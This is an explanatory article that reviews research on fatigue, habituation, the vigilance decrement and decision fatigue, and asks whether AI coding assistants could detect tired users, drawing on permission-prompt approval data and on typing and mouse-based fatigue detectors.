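# Should AI assistants detect and respond to user fatigue during long work sessions?

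## What fatigue is and what an AI assistant can see of it

Mental fatigue is a temporary drop in the ability or willingness to sustain mental effort after prolonged work. Airlines, hauliers and hospitals have long had to manage it. AI assistants are programs built on large language models that write text and code and increasingly carry out tasks on their own. They have created a new kind of long work session, in which a person spends hours instructing the assistant, reading its output and approving its actions. Because the assistant is present throughout, it could in principle estimate when the user's judgement is failing and respond, for example by suggesting a break or holding back a risky action. Whether it should depends first on the kind of fatigue and on how much of it shows in the information the assistant receives.

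A software developer might be in the sixth hour of a session with Claude Code, a coding assistant made by the AI company Anthropic. Each time the assistant proposes a command, she approves or rejects it in a prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports dozens or hundreds of such decisions a day. Since August 2026 an automated check has replaced most of these prompts by default on several plans, but the company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This developer is working on a live database, so she has kept the prompts on. She read every command in the first hour, but now she approves each one within a second or two, and the next one will delete customer records.

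A user who approves an AI assistant's prompts without paying close attention may have slept badly, may be worn out after six hours of concentration, or may have learned that the prompts are almost always harmless. The industry calls all of this "approval fatigue". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as the condition in which people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving", and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses nearly the same words. That describes a behaviour but not its cause, which is a problem because the remedy depends on the cause.

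### Five states under one name

Sleepiness is the drive to fall asleep. *Fatigue in Aviation* (Wingelaar-Jagt, Wingelaar and colleagues, 2021) traces it to lost sleep, hours awake and the body clock, whereas mental fatigue comes mainly from time on task and workload. Attention is lowest between roughly 2 and 6 a.m. and dips again between 2 and 4 p.m., so it is likely to be lower in a sixth hour of work that ends at 3 a.m. than in one that ends at noon. Sleep relieves sleepiness, but a quiet pause may not. *Will Break for Productivity* (Franklin, Hodas and Lerman, 2017) cites earlier work in which rest or inactivity made drowsiness worse but eased mental fatigue.

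The natural remedy for mental fatigue is a pause or a change of task. A person can feel mentally fatigued without wanting to sleep. *A Proposal for a Unifying Set of Definitions of Fatigue* defines the feeling as a need for rest, or as a mismatch between a person's effort and their performance.

The two states interact. Wingelaar-Jagt and colleagues point out that an undemanding task may not be stimulating enough to hold off underlying sleepiness, and clicking through routine prompts is among the least demanding kinds of office work. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air transport, includes both states in a single definition of fatigue. A combined definition is reasonable for an airline, which influences both its crews' rest and their workload by setting their rosters. It is much less useful for an AI assistant, which may know how long the user has been working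 on the task but nothing about how she slept.

The vigilance decrement is the decline in people's detection of rare events as a monitoring task goes on. It comes from the task itself, which is long and monotonous and rarely presents anything to detect. A break or a well-timed interruption can restore performance. Most of what researchers know about the decrement builds on one wartime experiment, described below.

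Decision fatigue is the disputed claim that making many decisions in a row makes later ones worse or more automatic. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* sets out the underlying theory that each decision draws on a finite stock of self-control. The best-known evidence comes from Israeli parole hearings, where prisoners whose cases came up early in the day were more likely to get favourable rulings, and the rate of such rulings rose again after the lunch break. If the theory is right, taking a break or making fewer decisions should help.

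The evidence for decision fatigue is weaker than its fame suggests. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (2025) found no sign of the effect and makes a serious criticism of earlier studies. Most of them analysed existing records without registering a prediction beforehand, and almost any pattern can be made to fit afterwards. For example, doctors who prescribe more antibiotics late in a shift are said to be taking the easy option, but the same could have been said if they had prescribed fewer. *Intensive care physicians' experiences of decision fatigue* interviewed 19 intensive care doctors and recorded accounts of exhaustion and its perceived effects on their decisions. These accounts are good evidence of how the work feels, but weak evidence that the decisions got worse. The number of decisions a user has made is therefore, on its own, a poor reason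 for an assistant to conclude that the user is impaired.

Habituation means responding less to a prompt because one has seen it many times. It doesn't require tiredness, so even a well-rested developer may approve prompts without reading them carefully. Franklin and colleagues blur this distinction by listing habituation as a symptom of what they call cognitive depletion, but their list comes from a literature review and they had not yet tested it on users. Anthropic's figures fit habituation at least as well as exhaustion, since users approve 97% of permission prompts yet reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. Rest would do little to reduce habituation, and the obvious remedy is to show fewer prompts, so that the ones left are worth reading.

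Some recent uses of the word "fatigue" refer to none of these states. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, Allu and Kagan (2026) had people look for a live event they would like to attend, using ordinary filters, an AI chat window or both. The chat users spent 26% longer per session and often settled for one of the first suggestions. The researchers call this "prompting fatigue", meaning that people put effort into writing prompts and waiting for answers instead of examining the results. They measured time and choices but did not measure tiredness. "AI fatigue" is even vaguer and may mean only annoyance with AI tools.

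### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers patrolling the Bay of Biscay missed more German submarines the longer they were on watch, although they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why, and he published his results in 1948.

In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes Mackworth's apparatus as a plain white face with a 6-inch pointer that moved one step every second. Occasionally the pointer skipped a step, and participants had to report the skip. There were 12 skips in 20 minutes, or about one in every hundred steps. Some participants watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours with a 30-minute break between them.

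The textbook chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that detection fell about 10 percent within the first half hour, then declined more slowly over the rest of the two hours. The break restored it fully. A telephone message after an hour, urging the participant to try harder, did the same for a while. Warning people in advance to expect more signals in a supposed danger zone made no difference. Interrupting people at the right moment seems to have helped more than briefing them beforehand, so adding another "please review carefully" to an approval screen may not help.

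Shalev calls the decline drastic, but Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies of simple visual signals and found only a small loss for stationary signals. That loss was essentially complete in about 35 minutes. Losses were larger with moving signals, like Mackworth's pointer, and Teichner attributed the difference to tired eyes. He was also scathing about the data, because few experimenters had established how well people detected the signal before the watch began, and many averaged results over 10 to 30 minutes, which hides the period when performance changes fastest.

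A second dispute is over what declines. An observer who reports fewer skips may have become worse at telling a skip from an ordinary step, or less willing to report one when unsure. False reports help to separate the two, because an observer who has only become more cautious makes fewer of those as well. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces this dispute through some 75 years of experiments. Two teams reached opposite conclusions as early as 1963, and more recent work has challenged the idea that the ability to discriminate drops. Klein and Feltmate add a third possibility, that the observer has temporarily stopped attending to the display. Similarly, the developer may no longer be able to tell a dangerous command from a safe one, may have grown reluctant to object on a mere suspicion, or may not be reading the commands.

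Findings from the clock test may not apply directly to code review. In *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) reserve the word vigilance for monitoring for rare but critical events, and distinguish it from the more intense attention required by tasks such as city driving. Approving routine commands seems closer to vigilance, while working out why a program fails seems closer to the more intense kind of attention. Studies of task complexity have also given contradictory results. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments with 6 to 36 signal sources in which the decrement was slight or absent over several hours, and another with three displays in which it began with the first signal.

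### Ratings, reaction times and workload

Two of the three instruments researchers mostly use to measure these states are the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale and the psychomotor vigilance test. The Karolinska scale is a self-rating from 1, extremely alert, to 9. *Neurophysiological mental fatigue assessment for developing user-centered Artificial Intelligence* describes 9 as extremely sleepy and fighting sleep. The scale takes seconds to fill in and captures how someone feels at that moment. The psychomotor vigilance test lasts five to ten minutes. A light appears at unpredictable intervals of a few seconds, and the person presses a button as soon as they see it. Researchers look at how much the reaction times vary and count lapses, which are very slow or missing responses. Sleep loss clearly affects the results.

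The third, the NASA Task Load Index or NASA-TLX, is a questionnaire about the work. People rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, along with their own effort, frustration and performance. A high score means the task felt hard, but the person may not be tired afterward. Researchers still sometimes use the index as part of a fatigue score.

People can feel sleepier without performing worse. In *Differentiating linked cognitive states under task demand and sleep restriction*, Rivas-Vidal, Calvo Cordoba and colleagues (2026) tested 27 people, mostly police officers, soldiers and firefighters, about two hours before bedtime, and again immediately after waking them from roughly two hours of sleep. Sleepiness ratings rose on every task, but accuracy on a memory task only fell from 93% to 92%, and the share of radio messages participants handled correctly in a simulated cockpit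 rose from 80% to 90%.

Two hours of sleep does not improve radio work, and practice probably hid some of the damage because the sleepy session always came second. The researchers also suggest that the short sleep may have brought some recovery, offset by grogginess on waking. Even so, a detector that relied on how participants said they felt would have flagged many whose measured work was no worse.

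A companion study with 40 participants compared easy and hard versions of the same tasks. The easy version of the memory task left people sleepier, while the hard one left them with higher fatigue scores. These results separate sleepiness from fatigue less clearly than they appear to, because the fatigue score included the workload ratings and would have risen with difficulty anyway.

Effort explains part of the gap between how tired people say they are and how well they perform. A motivated person can hold off the effects of sleep loss for a day or more, and will perform well on a short test while feeling dreadful. Ratings can also understate fatigue. Franklin and colleagues warn that people intent on finishing a task may misjudge their own fatigue, and that experts may not feel the usual signs or may not admit to them. The choice of questionnaire matters too. After a monotonous 45-minute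 drive, *Beyond the time-on-task* found a significant rise on the Karolinska scale but only a marginal one on a fatigue questionnaire designed for longer-lasting symptoms. An assistant that asks users whether they are tired will learn how they say they feel, which may be a poor guide to how well they will make their next decision.

### What reaches the assistant

By default, an assistant has none of these instruments, only the by-products of the work. The language model works from the text of the user's messages, the files in use and the results of earlier commands. The product around the model can log more, and may or may not pass it on to the model. Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code used approvals and rejections, the number of prompts earlier in a session, and the standing permissions that users had set for themselves.

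| Information | Does the assistant normally have it? | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of messages, typing errors, repeated requests | Yes | Possibly mental fatigue or sleepiness |
| Accept and reject choices | Yes, where the tool asks for approval | Habituation, vigilance decrement |
| Number of earlier prompts in the session | Yes, if the product counts them | Habituation, time on task |
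| Time between a prompt and the answer | Sometimes; it requires timestamps | Whether the user could have read the prompt |
| Local time of day | Often not | Sleepiness |
| Sleep last night, hours awake | No, unless the user mentions it | Sleepiness |
| Hours worked elsewhere that day | No | Mental fatigue |
| What the user actually looked at | No | Vigilance decrement, habituation |

An AI assistant can see almost nothing of the main causes of sleepiness. The best-recorded behaviour is a run of quick approvals, but habituation produces the same pattern in rested people. Session length is a rough guide at best. The developer's six hours may include a two-hour lunch with the window left open, or may follow four hours of meetings that the tool did not record.

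A system that tries to fill these gaps is a detector, meaning a rule or model that uses signals to estimate whether the user is impaired. Its sensitivity is the share of impaired users it flags, and its specificity is the share of unimpaired users it does not flag. Neither figure by itself gives the predictive value, which is the share of flagged users who are impaired. Measuring any of these requires an independent way to tell who is impaired. If the builders use Karolinska ratings for this, their detector will estimate felt sleepiness, and it could score very well on the 27 people in Rivas-Vidal's sleep study without identifying any bad decisions.

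## Does judgement decline during long sessions?

In August 2026 Anthropic published a direct test of whether people who approve an AI assistant's commands notice a dangerous one. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

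Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more other prompts. Anthropic was arguing for its automated check, which it reports blocked 89% of the same commands regardless of session length.

Session length explains few of these failures. If the 17% catch rate had held throughout, the testers would have caught roughly 179 commands instead of 143, and about 874 of the 910 misses would still have happened. On these figures, perfectly detecting and curing fatigue would have changed the outcome for about one tester in thirty.

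The fall from 17% to 5% is also hard to interpret. Anthropic does not define "early", give the number of testers who reached 50 prompts, or say whether the vendor placed the dangerous prompt at random. If only 20 testers got that far, 5% would mean that one of them caught it, and a result that low would happen by chance about one time in eight. With 200 testers, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Random placement matters because the testers who reach 50 prompts may be the ones who click fastest from the start. Tasks that generate many prompts may also involve more unusual commands, which would make a dangerous one stand out less.

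Other features of the test may have lowered the catch rate throughout. The testers were working on a project that was not theirs, and a mistake would have had no consequences for them. The post calls them professional testers, while the caption of Anthropic's chart calls them "paid developers". The difference matters because someone who rarely uses a command line may not recognise a destructive command at any point in the session. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in a low human score. Presentation alone probably doesn't explain a gap this wide, but the test is worth repeating independently.

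In ordinary use, people approve 97% of prompts but reject 39% of plans. This contrast is weaker evidence for the same conclusion, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% were harmless, and a user may reject a plan because she prefers another approach. The number of people who choose to see fewer prompts is a clearer sign. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts bypassed.

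Developers describe their own behaviour more favourably. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Nearly half said they read the requests carefully, and 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Yet 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. The researchers link that change mainly to growing familiarity, so it is poor evidence of a decline within one session. In interviews before the survey, one practitioner called careful reading exhausting. Another said that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster, but that complaint need not reflect fatigue.

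### Tiredness, habituation or rarity

Tiredness, habituation and the low-prevalence effect would each explain a catch rate that falls as prompts accumulate. The testers could become habituated because they see the same kind of prompt repeatedly. The low-prevalence effect is people's tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

People miss more targets when targets are rare, an effect psychologists have studied mostly with visual searches. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when researchers cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that the effect occurs even in trained radiologists and airport security officers, and also in drivers watching for hazards.

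As with Mackworth's clock, more misses may mean poorer discrimination or more reluctance to object, and signal detection theory puts a number on each. Let H be the share of dangerous commands a reviewer stops and F the share of safe commands she stops by mistake. The function z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Her ability to discriminate is then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

and her criterion, or reluctance to object, is

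c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

A reviewer with a d′ of 2 and a c of 0 stops 84% of dangerous commands and 16% of safe ones. If c rises to 0.8 while d′ stays the same, she stops only 58% of the dangerous commands and about 4% of the safe ones. She misses more than twice as many dangerous commands, even though she can tell them from safe ones as well as before.

Rarity seems to affect almost only the criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer "absent", by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while the change in discrimination was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The shift towards "absent" is almost certainly real, but it may be smaller than 1.8, because small studies reported the largest shifts and more than half of the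 eligible results lacked the data needed for inclusion.

The shift was also larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. A developer gets similar feedback each time she approves a command and it runs without trouble. She has much more evidence about how rare danger is after fifty harmless prompts than after five. The low-prevalence effect could therefore produce a fall like Anthropic's in people who are not tired.

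People did much better in a study where objectionable actions were common. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 34 people from outside the software industry approve or deny 18 actions by a simulated assistant, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. They blocked about 60% of those seven. They were also selective, with 88% allowing an unrequested call to the airport but only 21% allowing a public post announcing that the user was travelling. They spent just under eight seconds on each decision, and the whole study took about 11 minutes. The gap between this 60% and the other study's 13.6% fits the low-prevalence effect, but the studies also differed in their participants, their tasks and the wording of their prompts, which Yan wrote in plain language.

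A break would help to tell the explanations apart, because they make different predictions about it.

| Explanation | Catch rate after a break | What else should raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Tiredness | Recovers, then falls again as work continues | Shorter sessions or a change of task |
| Habituation | Changes little, perhaps with a brief recovery | Fewer prompts, or prompts that look different |
| Low prevalence | Stays the same, because danger is as rare as before | More frequent targets, with feedback |

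Anthropic reports no comparison of testers before and after a break. There is some evidence on the remedy in the last row. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways Wolfe and colleagues tried to reduce misses, including pairing up searchers and forcing people to respond more slowly. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. A product could imitate those bursts by planting known errors in the work to see whether the reviewer catches them.

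One recent experiment suggests that rarity and flagging attention are hard to separate as causes of missed targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some participants and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the participant had just been thinking about the search or about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the increase in misses when the T was rare. If that holds more widely, a break might help even when rarity is the underlying problem, because it interrupts the monotony that makes minds wander.

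Mind wandering fits the developer in the sixth hour less well. Participants whose minds had wandered took longer to answer that no target was present, whereas she approves commands within a second or two. Her fast approval looks more like habituation, or like she has come to expect that the next command will be safe.

### Over a million mammograms

Studies of people doing their real jobs carry special weight, because laboratory participants know that nothing depends on their answers, but there are few such studies. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) counted 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in the medical database Medline, but only four earlier ones from real work. A brief wartime report on radar operators found a decline after 30 to 45 minutes. A later study of 16 radar operators found none. Airport screeners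 who could work for up to an hour detected as many simulated threats as colleagues who stopped after 20 minutes. In Norwegian breast screening, the number of cancers that radiologists detected fell slightly over the first 100 cases.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues then studied how 360 experts read the mammograms of 1,069,566 women in England. Only about one woman in a hundred had cancer. The experts set their own pace and took breaks when they chose. Their rate of cancer detection did not fall over as many as 200 consecutive cases, which took most of them more than two hours.

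Their behaviour still changed during a session. They called back 4.66% of women for further tests at the start, but only 3.24% by the 200th case, and their average time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds. Cancer detection did not decline, so fewer healthy women were recalled unnecessarily and overall accuracy improved. After a break of at least 20 minutes, the experts recalled a larger share of women again, though not as large as at the start of a working day.

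These results suggest that a break can change how readily people raise an alarm without changing how many real problems they find. Whether the same would happen with permission prompts depends on how readily the reviewer objects to begin with. The English experts recalled four or five women for each one with cancer, so they could recall fewer and lose only doubtful cases. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the Norwegian radiologists may have started from a different point, where a similar change made them miss some cancers. A Claude Code user who rejects 3% of prompts, and would probably miss a dangerous one, has no such room to object less. If a pause made her more willing to object, she might well catch more dangerous prompts.

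The English study is observational, and letting the experts choose their own breaks may have hidden some fatigue, since a reader who noticed her concentration slipping could stop. The researchers ruled out several other explanations. In part of the data, two experts read the same batch in opposite orders, and both sped up and recalled fewer women as they went on, so the pattern did not come from easier cases at the end. The pattern also appeared when the researchers compared only sessions above a given length. The finding is good evidence that two hours of skilled, self-paced checking need not damage detection, but weaker evidence about someone who has to answer prompts whenever an assistant produces them.

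### The "brain fry" survey

Many people who work with AI say it tires them. In *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies for Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy. Among those who used AI, 14% said they had experienced what the researchers call "AI brain fry". ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* reports a figure of 18% for software engineering and development and 26% for marketing. Participants described a buzzing feeling, mental fog, slower decisions and headaches.

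Overseeing AI seemed to be more tiring than just using it. Rogelberg (2026) writes in *'AI brain fry' is real* that workers whose AI tasks needed close oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Close oversight included reading and interpreting what a model had written, so the finding applies to much of the developer's day.

The 14% comes from a single yes-or-no question. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*, people were asked whether they had *ever* experienced mental fatigue resulting from excessive use or oversight of AI tools beyond their cognitive capacity. Someone who had felt this on one afternoon in two years could answer yes. Because the cause is part of the question, anyone who answers yes has to attribute the fatigue to AI, even if that day's meetings contributed just as much. The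 other 86% of AI users said this had never happened to them.

The reported harms rest on the same kind of evidence. Workers with brain fry said they made more mistakes, but the published summaries mention no check of their work. Of those reporting brain fry, 34% intended to leave their employer, against 25% of the others. Unhappiness at work could lead people to report both brain fry and an intention to leave. BCG writes only that AI tools "may be causing" the exhaustion. It also advises companies on introducing AI, and its researchers recommend that managers redesign roles and provide training. The survey shows that a sizeable minority of workers recognise the feeling, but it does not measure whether their approvals get worse when they have it.

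### The dispute over decision fatigue

If decision fatigue is real, an assistant could simply count the user's decisions and step in after a certain number. The Israeli parole study made the idea famous because it found a very large effect, with the share of favourable rulings falling from about 65% to almost zero within each sitting.

The researchers treated the order of cases as random. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard soon replied that it was not, because the board tended to group cases by prison and to hear prisoners without a lawyer last, and those prisoners seldom win parole. Andreas Glöckner later showed by simulation that sensible time management could produce much of the pattern. Favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break will end each sitting with short refusals. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field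 data from healthcare* notes that later work on judges has had mixed results, and that an unpublished attempt to repeat the finding showed a weaker effect.

Laboratory experiments have also cast doubt on the underlying theory, known as ego depletion, that people have a finite stock of self-control. In 2016 Martin Hagger, Nikos Chatzisarantis and colleagues reported a preregistered experiment that 23 laboratories had run on more than 2,000 people. Participants did a demanding or an easy letter-spotting task and then a test of self-control, on which the two groups performed almost equally. Roy Baumeister, who had developed the theory, objected that the first task did not tax self-control enough. He may be right, but if the effect disappears when researchers choose a slightly different tiring task, the theory is of little use to a product that has to recognise tired people across all kinds of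 work.

Nurses on telephone helplines for medical advice judge one case after another, so their work is a closer parallel to an afternoon of approvals. *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (Allan et al., 2019) analysed about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses on a Scottish helpline. The odds that a nurse would send the caller to another health professional the same day rose by 5.5% with each call since the last break, and by an average of 49% from just after one break to just before the next.

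This is weaker evidence for breaks than it looks, because the time since the start of the shift made no significant difference. If decisions used up a mental resource that only rest could restore, and short breaks restored it only partly, some effect should have built up over the day. Sending a caller to be seen the same day is the clinically safest choice, so the study found that nurses became more cautious and used more resources, but not that they made more mistakes.

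A Swedish team later ran a stricter test on a similar service. The team registered its predictions in advance and drew on 231,076 calls handled by 174 nurses, although the main comparisons used far fewer. One compared nurses in the early afternoon, when the morning and afternoon shifts overlap. Nurses on the morning shift had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had worked for just over half an hour. Both groups took calls more or less at random from the same queue.

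The team predicted that tired nurses would rate cases as more urgent and more often choose their own usual rating for that kind of complaint. In 9,648 overlapping calls, the morning nurses' urgency ratings were only 0.05 standard deviations higher. Their odds of choosing their usual rating were 7% higher, which was well within the margin of error. In a second comparison, of 3,794 calls just before and after breaks, both measures differed slightly in the opposite direction to the prediction.

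*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* reports that the data in each of its four main tests were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted one. That ratio overstates the evidence against an effect, because the statistical model allowed for effects far larger than anyone would expect, which counts against small ones. The estimated effects are a better guide. They rule out the effect of 0.2 standard deviations that the study was designed to detect, but not one of about 0.1. The study also measured how urgent the nurses thought a case was, not whether they were right. A tired nurse who overrated some cases and underrated others could have the same average as a fresh one.

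The same data contain a time-of-day pattern that could easily be mistaken for decision fatigue. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning and 21.1% at around midnight, probably because people who ring at midnight have more urgent problems.

*Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* covers about 2 million visits to Israeli army clinics. Doctors granted sick leave in 12.4% of visits at 8 a.m. and 8.0% at 4 p.m., while emergency referrals rose from 2.3% to 3.0%. The researchers attribute these changes to decision fatigue, but soldiers who wake up ill may well go to the clinic first thing, which could also explain the higher rate of sick leave in the morning. The researchers also measured antibiotic prescriptions and spinal X-rays, because earlier work had found them sensitive to decision fatigue, but neither showed a consistent trend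 over the day.

The medical studies have mixed results. *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2025) covered 82 studies, most of them quantitative, and found a significant effect in 45% of the cases that tested for one, far more than chance would produce. The review also found that researchers defined decision fatigue inconsistently and measured it poorly. Freedom to choose definitions and measures makes positive results easier to obtain. Some of the effects may be real in particular jobs, but there is no good evidence for a general decline that an assistant could predict by counting decisions.

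### Which declines have good support

The strongest evidence is that people, including experts, miss rare dangers and grow less willing to object as they learn how rare the dangers are, which can happen without fatigue. There is also good evidence that people pay less attention to prompts they see repeatedly, although developers who stop reading them may partly be deliberately trading safety for speed. Attention reliably declines over time in some monotonous laboratory tasks (the "vigilance decrement"), but it is uncertain whether this happens in skilled work. People often complain of mental fatigue from overseeing AI, but none of these studies measured both that fatigue and the quality of people's approvals.

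The developer about to approve the deletion of customer records has been working for six hours and has already approved hundreds of harmless commands. There is stronger evidence for worrying about the repeated approvals than about the long hours. An experiment could measure how much the hours add to the risk by showing participants a dangerous prompt at a random point, giving half of them a break just before it, and varying how many dangerous prompts they had seen earlier.

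## Signals from typing, mouse movement, eyes and wearables

Hours worked are a crude guide to fatigue, so researchers have tried to measure it more directly through typing rhythm, mouse movement, the eyes or the heartbeat. One published accuracy figure, above 98%, is unreliable. In the most informative typing study, the detector caught about 70% of changes between a rested state and grogginess after deep sleep. None of the studies below reports whether its detector could identify people who were making worse decisions.

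### Typing

A keyboard produces two timed events for every key, a press and a release. The survey *Keystroke Dynamics* (2023) defines hold time as the time between pressing and releasing a key, and latency as the time between consecutive presses or consecutive releases. Suppose the developer types "rm", pressing R at 0 milliseconds and releasing it at 90, then pressing M at 150 and releasing it at 230. Her hold times are 90 and 80 milliseconds, the latency between presses is 150, and the gap between releasing R and pressing M is 60. Researchers usually measure corrections by counting presses of the delete key.

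To build a detector, researchers divide the typing into samples and turn each into a set of numbers, such as the average and spread of the hold times. They label each sample as tired or rested and train a classifier, a program that learns to predict the label from the numbers. Errors in the labels limit how accurately the classifier can detect fatigue.

The 98.11% comes from *Recognition of human daytime fatigue using keystroke data* (Ulinskas, Damaševičius and colleagues, 2018). Four people in Lithuania, aged 22 to 33, copied a set text three times a day for two weeks. The researchers labelled morning typing as low fatigue, afternoon typing as medium and evening typing as high without measuring fatigue, so at best the classifier learned to distinguish times of day. Three of the four typed faster in the evening than in the morning, possibly from practice, since they were copying the same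 text for the third time that day.

The classifiers may not have learned to recognize even the time of day. A master's thesis, Ulinskas (2017), *Žmogaus nuovargio būsenos atpažinimo tyrimas naudojant kompiuterio klaviatūros klavišų paspaudimo dinamikos duomenimis*, covers the same four people, contains the same table of results and explains the method more fully. Using key timings alone, the classifiers were right 64% to 71% of the time about whether typing came from a particular time of day, such as the morning. If the three times of day were equally common, a program that always answered "no" would be right 67% of the time, which is also the average of the thesis's twelve figures.

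Accuracy rose well above that only after Ulinskas added average timings as extra features. Ulinskas seems to have calculated these averages separately for morning, afternoon and evening. If so, they revealed each test sample's label. The test data were also a random fifth of the same people's keystrokes, so the classifier had been trained on other keystrokes from the same sittings.

A related paper, *Analysis of keystroke dynamics for fatigue recognition* (2017), reports 91% accuracy. It appears to use different data, because *Detection of Mental Fatigue in the General Population* (Acien, Morales and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a study of 53 people typing a fixed password. Its classifier distinguished consecutive typing sessions, but people who keep retyping a password may well change their rhythm through practice, whether or not they are tired.

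Acien and colleagues ran a better test themselves. Fourteen healthy people each typed for four 15-minute sessions, two during the day when they felt rested and two at night just after being woken from deep sleep. Because 14 people are far too few to train a large neural network from scratch, the team started with TypeNet, a network already trained to recognise about 100,000 people by their typing, and trained one additional layer to separate rested from woken samples. The detector used how long each key was held and the gaps between keys over 150 keystrokes, but not which keys were pressed. Each test used a person whose data was left out of training.

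The detector compared two samples from the same person and judged whether their state had changed. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 72%. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case, here a pair with a real change, higher than a random negative one. Guessing would give 50%. At the chosen threshold, the detector missed about three in ten changes (69% sensitivity) and raised a false alarm on about a quarter of the unchanged pairs (73% specificity). A simpler classifier reached an AUC of 78% but needed five minutes of typing, or about 1,100 keystrokes.

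Combining evidence from successive samples reduced both kinds of error to 20% after slightly more than three samples. This result is less realistic because the researchers made each test sequence by joining 15 rested samples to 15 woken ones, whereas fatigue at work usually builds up gradually. The method also relied on labelled examples of the same person's typing in both states, which a new user would first have to provide.

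Grogginess after deep sleep is also closer to sleepiness than to the mental fatigue of six hours of concentration. The sleep study by Rivas-Vidal and colleagues shows that sleepier people do not always perform worse.

Acien and colleagues then applied their detector to nine months of everyday typing by 251 healthy volunteers. Average fatigue scores were lower in the morning and around midday than in the afternoon and at night. This pattern fits the daily rhythm of alertness, but the data contained no record of how tired anyone was. The differences may also reflect people typing different things at different hours. Three of the researchers worked for nQ Medical, a company that took part in the project.

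According to Acien and colleagues, a 2021 study by van Slooten at Eindhoven University of Technology found that adding typing features to sleep-related markers did not improve the detection of mental fatigue. Van Slooten cautioned that the fatigue labels came from subjective questionnaires. Still, if the result holds, asking users how they slept might reveal as much about their fatigue as logging their keystrokes.

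Evidence from real offices is more encouraging, but suggests that a single rule will not work for everyone. In a doctoral thesis at the University of Groningen, de Jong (2021) links typing dynamics to mental fatigue in everyday office work and reports that the effect of fatigue on typing depends on age. *Usefulness of Keystroke Dynamics Features in User Authentication and Emotion Recognition* found no universal set of typing features for recognising emotions and recommends adapting the model to each user. This usually means comparing each user's behaviour with their baseline, or normal behaviour.

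Sleepiness can be easier to estimate as a change from a person's own baseline. In *Drowsiness Detection for Office-based Workload with Mouse and Keyboard Data* (Natnithikarat, Lamyai and colleagues, 2019), 18 students and staff at a Thai institute checked bank transactions for an hour after lunch and rated their sleepiness on the Karolinska scale every three to eight minutes. A model's estimates from key hold time, delete presses and mouse movement correlated at 0.70 with the change since a person's first rating, but at only 0.36 with the rating itself.

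However, the change in sleepiness also correlated at 0.69 with time since the start of the session, so elapsed time alone would have predicted it about as well as the keyboard and mouse data. Participants also pressed delete less often as they became sleepier. They may have stopped noticing their mistakes, or they may have got better at entering the same username and password for each transaction.

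Participants had to confirm each transaction or report it as wrong, which is similar to the developer approving or rejecting a command. The researchers recorded whether each decision was correct, so they could have tested whether typing predicted bad approvals. The paper reports only how well typing predicted sleepiness.

### Mouse movement

Mouse software records the pointer's position many times a second. *Computer Mouse Movements as an Indicator of Work Stress* (Banholzer, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2021) defined a movement as lasting from when the pointer started moving until a click or a turn of the wheel. Speed was the distance travelled divided by the time taken. Accuracy was the share of recorded steps in which the pointer kept its direction, so frequent changes of direction lowered the score. The researchers kept only movements lasting between one and ten seconds, which removed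 many of the pauses that another study might count as a signal.

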